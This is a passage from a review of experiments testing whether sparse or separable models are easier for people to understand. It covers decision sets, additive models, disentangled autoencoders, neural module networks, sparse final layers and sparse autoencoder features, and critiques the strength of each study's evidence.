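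Trees are not always easier to understand than regressions. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Participants saw linear weights, a decision tree or both as approximations of the network's behavior. Weights helped most for wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most for mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. People using the tree made significantly less accurate predictions when they had to recall it than when they could read it. Slack and colleagues' participants could always see the model. Which format is easier to understand therefore depends on the shape of the relationship and on whether people can keep looking at the model, as well as on the number of parts.

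### Shorter rules and named concepts

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) varied the size of an explanation more finely, as did *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), by largely the same researchers. Both used decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules that people can scan for the one that applies. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to describe which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew.

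Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people and asked them to check whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 and added two tasks, making a recommendation and judging whether a changed observation would affect the answer. Removing people who failed the practice questions or took far too long over a question left 452 and 367 participants. The table gives the estimated seconds that each change added to the time taken to answer correctly, first for the food rules and then for the medicine rules.

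| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 15.3 / 11.8 | 7.9 / 13.0 |
| Each input term appearing once more | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

Longer rules slowed people down, although in the later study the effect was significant for only one of the two subjects. Repeating terms had little effect, and only one of the four estimates of that effect was significant. Some methods for learning decision sets try to keep rules from overlapping, which reduces repetition. These results suggest that designers would gain more by shortening the rules or introducing fewer new concepts.

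Accuracy changed much less than response time, and Lage and colleagues found that none of these changes affected it significantly. But they had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had kept only people who could already do the task, so added difficulty would mostly make answers slower. In their pilot studies, pressure to answer quickly made people much less accurate, so the same added difficulty could well cause mistakes when people are in a hurry.

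People were slower to use rules in which a name replaced a longer clause, in both studies and both subject areas. For example, suppose a rule applies on weekends when the alien is either checking the news or coughing. The rule can spell this out, or a separate line can first define "checking the news or coughing" as "windy", so that the rule needs only "weekend and windy". Narayanan and colleagues had expected people to be faster with the named version, because it replaces long clauses with short ones.

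Naming concepts slowed people down partly because each name adds a line. The rule sets had three concepts on average, so naming them added about three lines. At Narayanan and colleagues' rate of 3.8 seconds per line, this would account for about 11 of the 15 extra seconds for the food rules. But in the later study, three more lines would account for only 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 extra seconds. The definitions probably took longer than ordinary lines because people could skip rules that didn't apply but had to work through every definition. They also had to find the definition, remember the name and then look for it in another line. Lage and colleagues suggested that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the delay, but did not test this.

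The names may also have been too new to help. Lage and colleagues note that people remember the letters CIAFBINSA more easily as CIA, FBI and NSA, but this works because they already know the three agencies. Participants didn't already know "windy" as a name for coughing, and each question was about a different alien, so they had little chance to learn a name and use it again. Names might save time for someone who studies the same model for weeks. Narayanan and colleagues compared naming a concept in a rule set to naming a node in a neural network. Labeling every node could cause the same problem, because readers would have to learn the labels.

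*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) reports a newer experiment that tested grouping details separately from naming them. In it, 99 people learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from two explained examples of each, then classified new cases with no explanation in view. Some explanations grouped alternatives with the same effect, such as "water or mud", without naming the group. Some left out details that made no difference, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them. Others did both.

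Grouping made people more accurate than the full explanation did. Grouping and removal together made them faster and more accurate. Removal alone, which is the closest of the three to sparsity, did not significantly improve accuracy. The evidence is weak because only 15 people saw explanations with removal alone and the overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). Still, it suggests that the way details are organized can matter, as can the number of details.

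### Choosing a model and believing a rule

People may also want an explanation to help them choose between models. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested whether explanations help with this, using 796 participants and models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings. In each of ten trials, participants compared bar charts of the most important variables in two models and picked the model they thought would be more accurate. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The New York model was the correct choice because the test listings were from New York.

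The charts showed between 1 and 19 variables. Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of variables affected people's choices. The estimated effect was 0.02 on the log-odds scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.06. They presented the study as a test of whether the apartment findings generalize, not as an exact replication.

This is weak evidence against sparsity, for two reasons. The researchers varied how many variables the chart displayed, not how many the model used. Participants also found the task very hard. They were right 54.8 percent of the time with charts of random importances, which contained no information, and between 50.9 and 61.6 percent of the time with charts based on real models, depending on the method. If people can barely use an explanation, changing its length is unlikely to make much difference.

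People don't always prefer short explanations. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed people pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible. For example, one rule classified a mushroom as edible because it smelled of anise, while another listed its gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore color. The two rules in a pair usually covered a similar number of cases.

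Across 1,002 judgments, people showed no significant preference for shorter rules on any topic. They preferred longer rules about mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and plausibility) and the quality of life in cities (0.20), and had no clear preference for traffic accidents or movies. They may have preferred longer rules because they misread "and". In a rule, "and" limits the cases to those that meet both conditions, but in a phrase like "friends and colleagues" it usually includes everyone in either group. When the researchers screened a new group for this misunderstanding, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, with a correlation of 0.28.

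Preferring longer rules can be reasonable, because a rule with more conditions can be more reliable, and people in this experiment did not see how often each rule was right. Knowledge of the subject may also affect which models people prefer. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 100 students found larger models more comprehensible for a labor dataset, about which they probably knew something, but preferred smaller ones for prescribing contact lenses. They also cite a 1993 study in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

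These results don't show that people understand longer rules better. People who rate a rule's plausibility are judging whether to believe it, and they can believe a rule without being able to apply it. But the results are a problem for anyone who uses ratings to show that a sparse model is easier to understand, because people may do well on a prediction task with a model and still rate it poorly on a questionnaire.

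### Where fewer parts help

The best-supported benefits of fewer parts are that people can work through a model faster and, when they can see its workings, predict its output more accurately. The experiments give no good evidence that fewer parts help people follow sound advice, choose the more accurate model or notice mistakes. People's ratings can be higher or lower for models with fewer parts.

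People can predict a model's output well and still miss its mistakes, because predicting the output requires knowing only the model, while noticing a mistake also requires comparing the output with the world. In the apartment experiments, the people who best predicted the model's output belonged to the groups that were worst at correcting its mistakes. A developer who claims that a sparse model is safer to rely on therefore has to test people on cases where the model is wrong. Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, or flagging unusual inputs, may help them catch mistakes more than removing variables does.

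Most participants in these studies were online workers doing a paid task, with no particular reason to look for failures. An expert with more time may gain more from a short formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their three-bathroom apartment after reading the model's coefficients and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Their approach depended on inputs as simple as the number of bathrooms. The inputs to a sparse final layer in a deep network are harder to interpret because they result from a large computation.

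## Testing whether people understand separable parts better

A designer can build a model from parts that people can study one at a time, instead of limiting the number of parts. Researchers have tested three kinds of separable model on people. Additive models sum a separate curve for each variable. Disentangled representations are internal codes in which each dimension controls one property of the data. Neural module networks answer a question by running a series of small networks with names such as "find" and "count".

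### Adding up curves

An additive model has the same form as the pneumonia model, but without the terms for pairs of variables:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

D is the number of variables. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will die in the hospital, f(x) is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability.

Suppose β₀ is −2.48, which on its own means a risk of about 8 percent. A patient's age adds 0.9 and their breathing rate adds 0.5, so the total is −1.08 and the predicted risk is 25 percent. If the patient's breathing then slows until the breathing curve contributes −0.2, the total falls by 0.7 to −1.78, and the risk falls to 14 percent. Anyone can read the drop of 0.7 off the breathing curve without knowing the patient's age. But the parts are separable only on the scale on which the model adds them, because the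 change in risk does depend on age. For a younger patient whose age contributes −0.9, the same change in breathing lowers the risk from about 5 percent to 3 percent.

An interaction term for a pair of variables breaks this part-by-part reading. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

Both one-variable curves slope downward, so a person who saw only the curve for x₁ would expect the output to fall as x₁ rises. But when x₂ is 3, increasing x₁ from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.6 to 1.5, while increasing it from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 2.3 to 2.2. A person needs the interaction and the values of both variables to predict even the direction of the change.

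The split between curves and interactions is also partly arbitrary, because a model can store some of a variable's own effect in an interaction without changing any output. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) deals with this by moving as much of each variable's effect as possible into the one-variable curves before displaying them.

Despite these complications, *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposed adding a small number of pairs, because purely additive models were significantly less accurate than more complex ones. The benefit varies with the data. In Chang and colleagues' tests, adding pairs cut the error in predicting bicycle rentals from about 100 to about 50, but raised the best score on each of six yes-or-no prediction tasks by at most 1.3 points out of 100.

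### Doctors reviewing a risk model

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) asked twelve doctors at a German university hospital to review parts of an additive model with pairwise interactions. The model used data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in the hospital. Each doctor examined four of the model's 34 curves and four of its 34 heatmaps. The researchers had chosen half of these eight graphs for agreeing with medical knowledge and half for contradicting it.

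The doctors read values off the graphs correctly 91 percent of the time. When they judged statements about the graphs, such as that the risk was lowest at around 20 breaths per minute, they were right 83 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They did about as well with heatmaps as with curves, and their median rating of their own understanding was "certain".

The doctors then decided whether each graph should stay in the model. This step matters most in a case like the pneumonia model, where someone has to notice that the asthma term is dangerous and remove it. The doctors agreed with each other no more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so two doctors who could both read the graphs might well have approved different models. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards.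 Some kept only graphs that matched their medical knowledge, while others kept doubtful ones and would have treated the model's output with caution.

The study did not include a model without separable parts, so it can't show that separability helped. It does show that keeping the review manageable made the model less accurate. The researchers cut the inputs from 714 to 34 because the full set would have allowed more than 250,000 pairs of inputs. With fewer inputs, the chance that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived fell from 87 percent to 85 percent.

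### Jagged curves

Among the doctors' most common complaints were heatmaps with weak contrasts and curves that fluctuated with small changes in the input. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, measured how much a curve's shape matters. They recruited 57 people who had passed a graph-reading test and had them rate the mental effort that curves required, on a nine-point scale. The 144 curves came from three kinds of additive model fitted to 20 datasets. The best predictor of effort was the number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs:

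predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

This formula explained 86.4 percent of the variation in the curves' average ratings. Because of the logarithm, one more kink adds much less to the predicted effort when a curve already has many. In one example, three models' curves for the same variable had 4, 6 and 50 kinks, which gives predicted efforts of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1.

Two additive models with the same number of parts can therefore differ a lot in how hard they are to read. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that several such models often predict about equally well, so a designer can choose among them partly by how their curves look. But the ratings are people's own reports of effort, and people rated each curve alone, without labels or context. Kruschel and colleagues mention only a preliminary analysis linking predicted effort to mistakes in reading values.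 Choosing a smoother curve can also hide an error in the data, because a strange spike may be the only visible sign of it.

### Different curves, same predictions

Zhang and colleagues object that an additive model's curves may not be the only ones that fit. In the simplest case, adding 1 everywhere to one curve and subtracting 1 everywhere from another leaves every output unchanged, so the height of a single curve can't be interpreted by itself. This case is harmless, and designers can fix it by making each curve average zero.

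The problem is more serious when variables carry overlapping information. Suppose two variables, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. Then 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ give the same output for every case in the data, but x₂ appears irrelevant in the first formula, helpful in the second and harmful in the third. This is an example of concurvity, which occurs when a sum of curves for some variables can closely approximate a curve for another.

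Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it with artificial data on seven variables, three of which directly affected the outcome. A model that used those three had a test error of 0.528. Replacing one of them, X₅, with a variable that helped to produce it, X₃, gave an error of 0.539. That difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, which was about 0.01. A reader would conclude from the first model that X₅ matters and X₃ doesn't, and from the second the opposite. Penalizing correlated curves didn't solve the problem either. On data from the minimum function above, with strongly correlated inputs, the penalty made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly.

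This objection mostly concerns what people infer about the world. People can still use the displayed curves to predict a fitted model's output, because the model adds them up. But overlapping variables also make it harder to review the parts one at a time. The hospital model had a curve for a patient's total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness, and further curves for components of that score. Hegselmann and colleagues found that such curves have to be interpreted as a group, although a separable model should let people interpret each one separately.

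### Data scientists looking for errors

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) compared an additive model with a less separable one, a large set of decision trees. Participants examined the second model using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. The two models were almost equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904) at predicting from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

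In the first study, eleven data scientists each explored one of the models and answered questions designed to expose six common problems, several of which the researchers had planted in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predicted income spike at 38. Four of the eleven noticed something wrong. One user of the additive model saw the spike but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only three participants noticed that two inputs both recorded education. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

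In a survey of 197 data scientists, people with the additive model answered questions about the graphs more accurately than people with SHAP, felt more confident that they understood them, and reported less mental effort. The researchers also gave some participants graphs with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. Among these participants, those with the additive model were less confident than those with SHAP that the model was reasonable.

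But users of the additive model were no more likely to mention suspicions, and they did not rate the model less ready to deploy. Participants in all conditions generally considered the models ready, even with the nonsensical labels. Fewer than 2 percent could accurately describe what the vertical axis measured on the curves or on SHAP's equivalent plots.

The survey is good evidence that people read an additive model's graphs more easily than SHAP's. It is weaker evidence that separability made them easier to read, because the two groups saw different models through differently designed graphs. As in the apartment experiments, being better at reading a model did not make people much better at rejecting a bad one. Experience seems to have helped more, since people who had worked with machine learning for longer gave lower ratings for deployment.

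### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Additive models have separable inputs, and a network's internal code can also be separable. The networks tested here turn a code, which is a short list of numbers, into an image or another kind of data. If the code is disentangled, changing one number changes one property of the image, such as the size of a shape.

An autoencoder learns a code by compressing each image into a few numbers and reconstructing the image from them. This training does not encourage each number to control a single property. A variational autoencoder adds a penalty on the code, which many researchers believe makes the code easier to interpret.

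Researchers usually measure disentanglement without people, using artificial data whose true factors they know. One common measure is the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it takes the dimension of the code that carries the most information about that factor and subtracts the information carried by the second-best dimension:

MIG = average over factors of (I_best − I_second) / H

where I is the information a dimension carries about the factor and H is the factor's entropy, the total information needed to specify it. A MIG of 1 means that a single dimension captures each factor completely and no other dimension reveals anything about it. Another measure, the DCI disentanglement score, starts from the dimensions instead, and is high when each one is useful for predicting only one factor.

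Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether these differences matter to people. Their task worked as follows:

1. The computer picked two codes at random and displayed the image that each produced.
2. The participant moved sliders, one for each dimension, to make the first image match the second. The screen updated the image and a percentage of agreement as they moved.
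3. The participant succeeded on reaching 90 percent agreement, and could skip the question after 30 seconds of trying.

The experiment used two artificial datasets with five factors each. In dSprites, the factors are a shape's type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. In Sinelines, each example is a straight line plus a wave, with factors such as slope and frequency. A "ground-truth" model had one slider for each true factor. Fifteen people worked with all three models for each dataset.

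| Dataset and model | DCI | MIG | Questions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| dSprites, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Sinelines, plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Sinelines, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

On both datasets, people completed far more questions with the ground-truth model than with the plain autoencoder (p < 0.0001). The variational autoencoder came in between, although its differences from the other two were only marginally significant. Both disentanglement measures gave the same ranking, but with three models per dataset this is only a rough check on the measures. The measures can also miss things that matter to people. For example, one participant was confused because two sliders of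 the dSprites variational autoencoder moved the shape diagonally.

People could complete the task without understanding the sliders, by moving each one slightly and watching the percentage. Participants who talked through their reasoning said they did this when a model made no sense to them. One said it took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. But this method was slow, so the time limit put people who used it at a disadvantage. When participants understood a model, they knew which slider to move and in which direction.

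### A test that missed the difference

Ross and colleagues also tried a more conventional test on the same models. Participants saw one example and had to say whether a hidden dimension was low, medium or high, using other examples that showed the effect of varying that dimension. None of the differences between models was significant after correction for the large number of comparisons. In one version of the test on Sinelines, participants even did better with the plain autoencoder (81 percent correct) than with the ground-truth model (65 percent).

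The participants' comments explain why. People matched pictures by appearance without working out what the dimension did. The plain autoencoder's examples of "high" and "low" sometimes varied so little that matching was trivial. With the ground-truth model, matching was hard for rotation and for the phase of a wave, because a value near zero looks almost the same as a value near a full turn. The forced-choice test for single units also lets people match pictures by appearance, so a poor result on such a test doesn't necessarily mean that a model's parts are hard to understand.

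### Handwritten digits

Real data rarely come with known factors, so the researchers could not build a ground-truth model for their third dataset, images of handwritten digits. They compared five ways of learning a five-dimensional code. They tested each with 15 people and set a lower target of 75 percent agreement.

People completed 38 percent of the questions with the plain autoencoder, 40 percent with the variational autoencoder, and 51 percent with InfoGAN, another method designed to separate factors. They completed 62 percent with a β-TCVAE, a variational autoencoder with an extra penalty that makes the dimensions statistically independent. They did best, at 73 percent, with a version of the β-TCVAE that had also learned from labels to keep the digit's identity in its own dimension.

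When Ross and colleagues doubled the number of dimensions to ten, the average completion rates barely changed, at 35 percent for the plain autoencoder and 71 percent for the best model. But they excluded anyone who solved no questions, and kept only 42 percent of the people who tried the ten-dimensional autoencoder, compared with 88 percent for the best model, so the true gap was probably larger.

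The best model had advantages besides separation. Its users could pick the digit with a button, and all ten people in a smaller interview study mentioned how much this helped. A digit is also a concept everyone already knows, unlike the invented names that slowed people down when they read decision sets. The β-TCVAE without labels is a fairer test of separation alone, and its lead over the plain autoencoder was smaller.

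The models also differed in accuracy. The plain autoencoder reproduced unfamiliar digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE (errors of 15.5 and 25.4), so it could produce a wider variety of images and its users had more to search through. This can't fully explain the results, because the model with labels was more accurate than the β-TCVAE and still easier to use, and the ground-truth model for Sinelines was both perfectly accurate and the easiest to use.

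These experiments are the most direct evidence that people do better with separable parts, because participants had to use the parts to control the model's output. The experiments covered codes of five or ten dimensions. Ross and colleagues warn that a hundred dimensions might overwhelm people unless only a few matter at a time. If so, larger codes would need to be sparse as well as separable for people to understand them.

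### Clear steps and hidden failures

Neural module networks split a computation into steps, each handled by a separate module. Their designers choose the modules' jobs and names in advance, whereas researchers have to discover the modules in some other networks by studying the trained weights. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) introduced Stack-NMN, which answers questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. To answer "How many objects are right of the blue object?", the "find" module should highlight the blue object, the "transform" module should move the highlight to the objects on its right, and the "answer" module should count them.

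A controller network reads the question and gives each module a weight at every step. The network runs all the modules, averages their results by these weights, and stores the highlighted regions for later steps. Averaging lets ordinary training adjust the choice of modules along with the rest of the network. After training, one module typically had more than 98 percent of the weight, so people could read the process as a sequence of single steps.

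Hu and colleagues compared Stack-NMN with MAC, a network that repeats one general-purpose unit for twelve steps. Both display the words and image regions they focus on at each step, but only Stack-NMN displays a named operation. The researchers trained one version of Stack-NMN on sequences of modules that experts had specified and let another learn its own.

People first rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly they understood the steps. In a separate test, they saw the steps without the final answer and judged whether the network would get the question right. The network got half of the questions wrong, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

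| Network | Clarity rating | Correct judgments of success or failure (95% interval) | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert sequences | 3.47 | 54.5% (47.6 to 61.4) | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, learned sequences | 3.33 | 62.5% (55.8 to 69.2) | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% (49.6 to 63.4) | 98.9% |

People found the modular networks much clearer, although MAC usually had more steps to look through. The results of the second test don't support the paper's claim that it also shows people understood Stack-NMN better. Only the version with learned sequences did better than chance, and its interval overlaps heavily with MAC's. The interval widths imply about 200 judgments per network, but detecting a difference between 56.5 and 62.5 percent with 80 percent power would take roughly 1,050 per network.

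The version with the highest clarity rating also had the lowest score for predicting failures. Hu and colleagues suspect that this network learned to imitate the experts' sequences without solving problems that way. If so, people found its steps clear because the steps matched their expectations. The test also had people predict only whether the network would be right, not which answer it would give.

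### Modules that don't do their jobs

Researchers don't need people's ratings to check whether a module does what its name suggests. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, using networks that judge whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the network should find all the dogs, filter out those that aren't black, and compare the two counts. In one case, the network gave the right answer even though its "find" module had missed a dog. The module had apparently done part of the filtering itself. A person who trusted the module's name would have misunderstood how the network reached its answer.

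To measure this, experts marked the objects that each module should select in 536 examples. The researchers compared these with the modules' actual selections using an F1 score, which is high only if a module selects most of the right objects and few wrong ones. A basic network scored 0.11 out of a possible 0.89. The maximum was below 1 because the system that proposed candidate objects missed some of them. The researchers had supplied the correct sequence of modules for every sentence, so the errors came from the modules themselves. This network, too, was structurally modular but not functionally modular.

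Subramanian and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *A weaker counting module.* The original one had access to the image and could do the work of "find" and "filter" itself. Replacing it with one that could only count what earlier modules had selected raised the score to 0.28.
- *Hiding the rest of the sentence.* In modern language networks, the internal representation of "car" in "red car" also carries information about "red", so "find" may select only red cars and leave "filter" with nothing to do. The researchers removed the words that a module wasn't supposed to use.
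- *Teaching the modules directly.* Before the main training, they trained "find" and "filter" on another dataset that marked the correct objects.

All three together raised the score to 0.47, while the network's accuracy fell slightly, from 71.2 to 68.7 percent. That was still only about half the highest possible score, and the modules were much less reliable for rare objects. The "find" module scored 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins, so someone who checked only common cases would trust it too much.

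Each remedy also made the modules more faithful in a network that answers questions about written passages. Training some modules directly on what they should output raised the network's performance slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7, but removing a module that could answer any question in a single step lowered it from 63.5 to 60.8.

Networks whose modules did their named jobs were not consistently better at handling new combinations of steps. On the photographs, the least faithful network tended to generalize best. On the written passages, the researchers trained a network on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums. Training the modules directly raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3.

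## Testing sparse layers and sparse activations in deep networks

Most of the models in the experiments with human participants would fit on a page or two. A large deep network would not, so researchers usually make only one part of it sparse, such as the last layer, the activations, the weights or the attention. This may make that part easier to read without making the rest any clearer.

### A sparse final layer

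The last layer of an image classifier is usually a linear model. ResNet-50, for example, turns an image into 2,048 numbers, called deep features, and its last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this takes about two million weights. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced this layer with a sparse one and left the earlier layers unchanged.

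They fitted the new layer with the elastic net, a standard method in statistics. For a numerical outcome, it finds the weights β and constant β₀ that minimize

(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ [ (1 − α) ½‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁ ]

The first term is the prediction error over N training examples, where X contains their deep features and y contains their outcomes. The rest is a penalty, and λ sets its strength. The part with ‖β‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes many weights to exactly zero. The part with ‖β‖₂², the sum of their squares, tends to keep or drop similar features together. α sets the balance between the two parts. For classification, the method uses an error suited to predicted probabilities.

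Increasing λ produces a series of increasingly sparse layers. An accurate layer for ImageNet needs about 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048. In one standard ResNet-50, the sparse layer lowered accuracy from 74.0 to 72.2 percent.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether online workers could predict the network's behavior. Each worker saw five features that the layer used to recognize one class. Each feature appeared as an optimizer-generated picture of what activates it, with a number below showing the feature's importance. The worker picked which of three photographs best matched the features. The right answer was the one to which the network gave the highest probability for that class. The researchers ran 1,000 of these tasks for each layer and combined the answers of up to five workers per task.

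Workers chose correctly 63.0 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 percent with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.3 percent. The researchers never told workers the name of the class, which could have let them pick a photograph of a quill, for example, without looking at the features. In many tasks, the right photograph did not belong to the class, and workers still did better with the sparse layer (57.3 percent versus 30.6 percent).

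This is strong evidence that a sparse final layer helps people predict a deep network's behavior, because both layers used the same deep features and the task blocked the most obvious shortcut. But participants saw only a small part of the dense layer. The sparse layer used 39 features per class on average, so the five shown were about an eighth of the total. The dense layer used all 2,048, although the researchers showed only features with fairly large weights. The result shows that a small sample represents a sparse layer better than a dense one. This matters in practice because nobody will read 2,048 features, but the experiment does not show that the features themselves became clearer.

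The network was also unusual because the researchers had trained it to resist small, deliberate changes to images. They did this because generated pictures of an ordinary network's features are often hard to interpret. The two networks differed in accuracy (57.7 percent with the sparse layer and 61.2 percent with the dense one).

### Why a dense layer's largest weights mislead

Wong and colleagues tested the seemingly easier option of keeping the dense layer and reading only its largest weights. They limited each layer first to its top features and then to all the others. They used the top ten features for ImageNet and the top five for a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative.

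| Task and layer | Accuracy with all features | Top features only | All other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Sentiment, dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment, sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

On their own, the dense sentiment layer's top five features do little better than guessing, and removing them barely affects accuracy. An explanation based on those five would therefore describe features the model hardly needs. One of the top three features for positive sentiment also responded to negative words. The top features probably matter so little because many deep features carry overlapping information, so hundreds of small weights can together outweigh or replace a few large ones. Overlapping variables cause the same problem in additive models.

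Sparse layers do not always avoid this problem. One classifier of severely toxic comments did no better than chance when it used only the top five features of its sparse layer.

Wong and colleagues also used sparse layers to look for flaws. They examined a comment classifier that its developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version, such words made up 43 percent of the words associated with features for *non-toxic* comments. The retraining had apparently reversed the bias instead of removing it. When the word "christianity" was added to comments that the sparse version had correctly classified as toxic, it classified 74 percent of them as non-toxic. The original dense version classified 62 percent of the same altered comments as non-toxic, so the sparse layer had revealed a flaw that was also present in the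 dense version.

The apartment experiments gave little reason to expect that fewer parts help people notice mistakes. But the researchers who found this flaw were looking for one and could test their suspicion on new inputs. No comparison group searched the dense layer for the same flaw, so the case shows that sparse layers can help with debugging, but not how much they help.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

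A sparse final layer is hard to read if its deep features each mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture without changing the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained one for each main component of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations x as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction from a learned dictionary, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on the current input, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part the sum does not reproduce. The dictionary had 64 times as many entries as x has numbers. Training minimized the size of ε(x) plus 0.1 times the sum of the feature strengths, a penalty that favors using few features at once.

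For the toy network that stored five features as the corners of a pentagon, an ideal dictionary would have five entries, one for each corner, and an input with one feature present would need only one entry. Pythia's autoencoders fell short of this ideal. They did not capture 1 to 15 percent of the variation in the activations, and in most components between about 50 and 200 features were active at once.

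Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable these features and the model's own neurons were, from 0 to 100. For each feature or neuron, raters saw the words that activated it most, the words whose probability changed most when the researchers set its activation to zero or its average, and example texts shaded by its activation.

| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
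|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on matching verbs to their subjects | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on classifying people's professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The random samples give the fairest comparison, and in them features scored 20 points higher than neurons. The other rows cover units in circuits, the parts of the model that carry out a particular task. Features in circuits were rated higher than random features, while neurons in circuits scored about the same as random neurons. A random sample may therefore understate how readable features are in the circuits where people need to read them. The profession task was an easy case because many of its features respond to gendered pronouns or names.

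The paper calls the raters crowdworkers, but they were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety whom Marks and colleagues recruited through a Slack channel. Some may have recognized which units came from an autoencoder and known that researchers expect those to be clearer. The raters also tended to describe units by topic ("text about politics") and overlook grammar ("plural nouns"), so a unit could get a high rating even if the rater's description of it was wrong. The paper gives only average ratings, without error ranges.

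A second experiment is more convincing because someone had to use the features. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read the most influential features and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. The researchers could not interpret the neurons well enough to repeat the procedure with them, so they used the balanced data to find the neurons most responsible for gender. Removing those neurons raised accuracy only to 75.5 percent, even though using the balanced data gave this method an unfair advantage. The experiment is evidence that people can use sparse features to correct a known kind of error, but it covers only one classification task.

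### Limiting how many units are active

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues has sparse activations built in, so it needs no separate autoencoder. In each of its five layers, one part is wide and sparse:

output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in and V_out are tables of weights. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. In the main model, K is 8 and the layer has 8,192 units, so the average unit is active on about one token in a thousand.

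Setting activations to exactly zero matters because weakening them may not prevent superposition. An earlier design called SoLU only weakened the smaller activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer normalization, which rescales activations, could then allow superposition to continue. Units could appear to represent single concepts while the weak activations still carried others.

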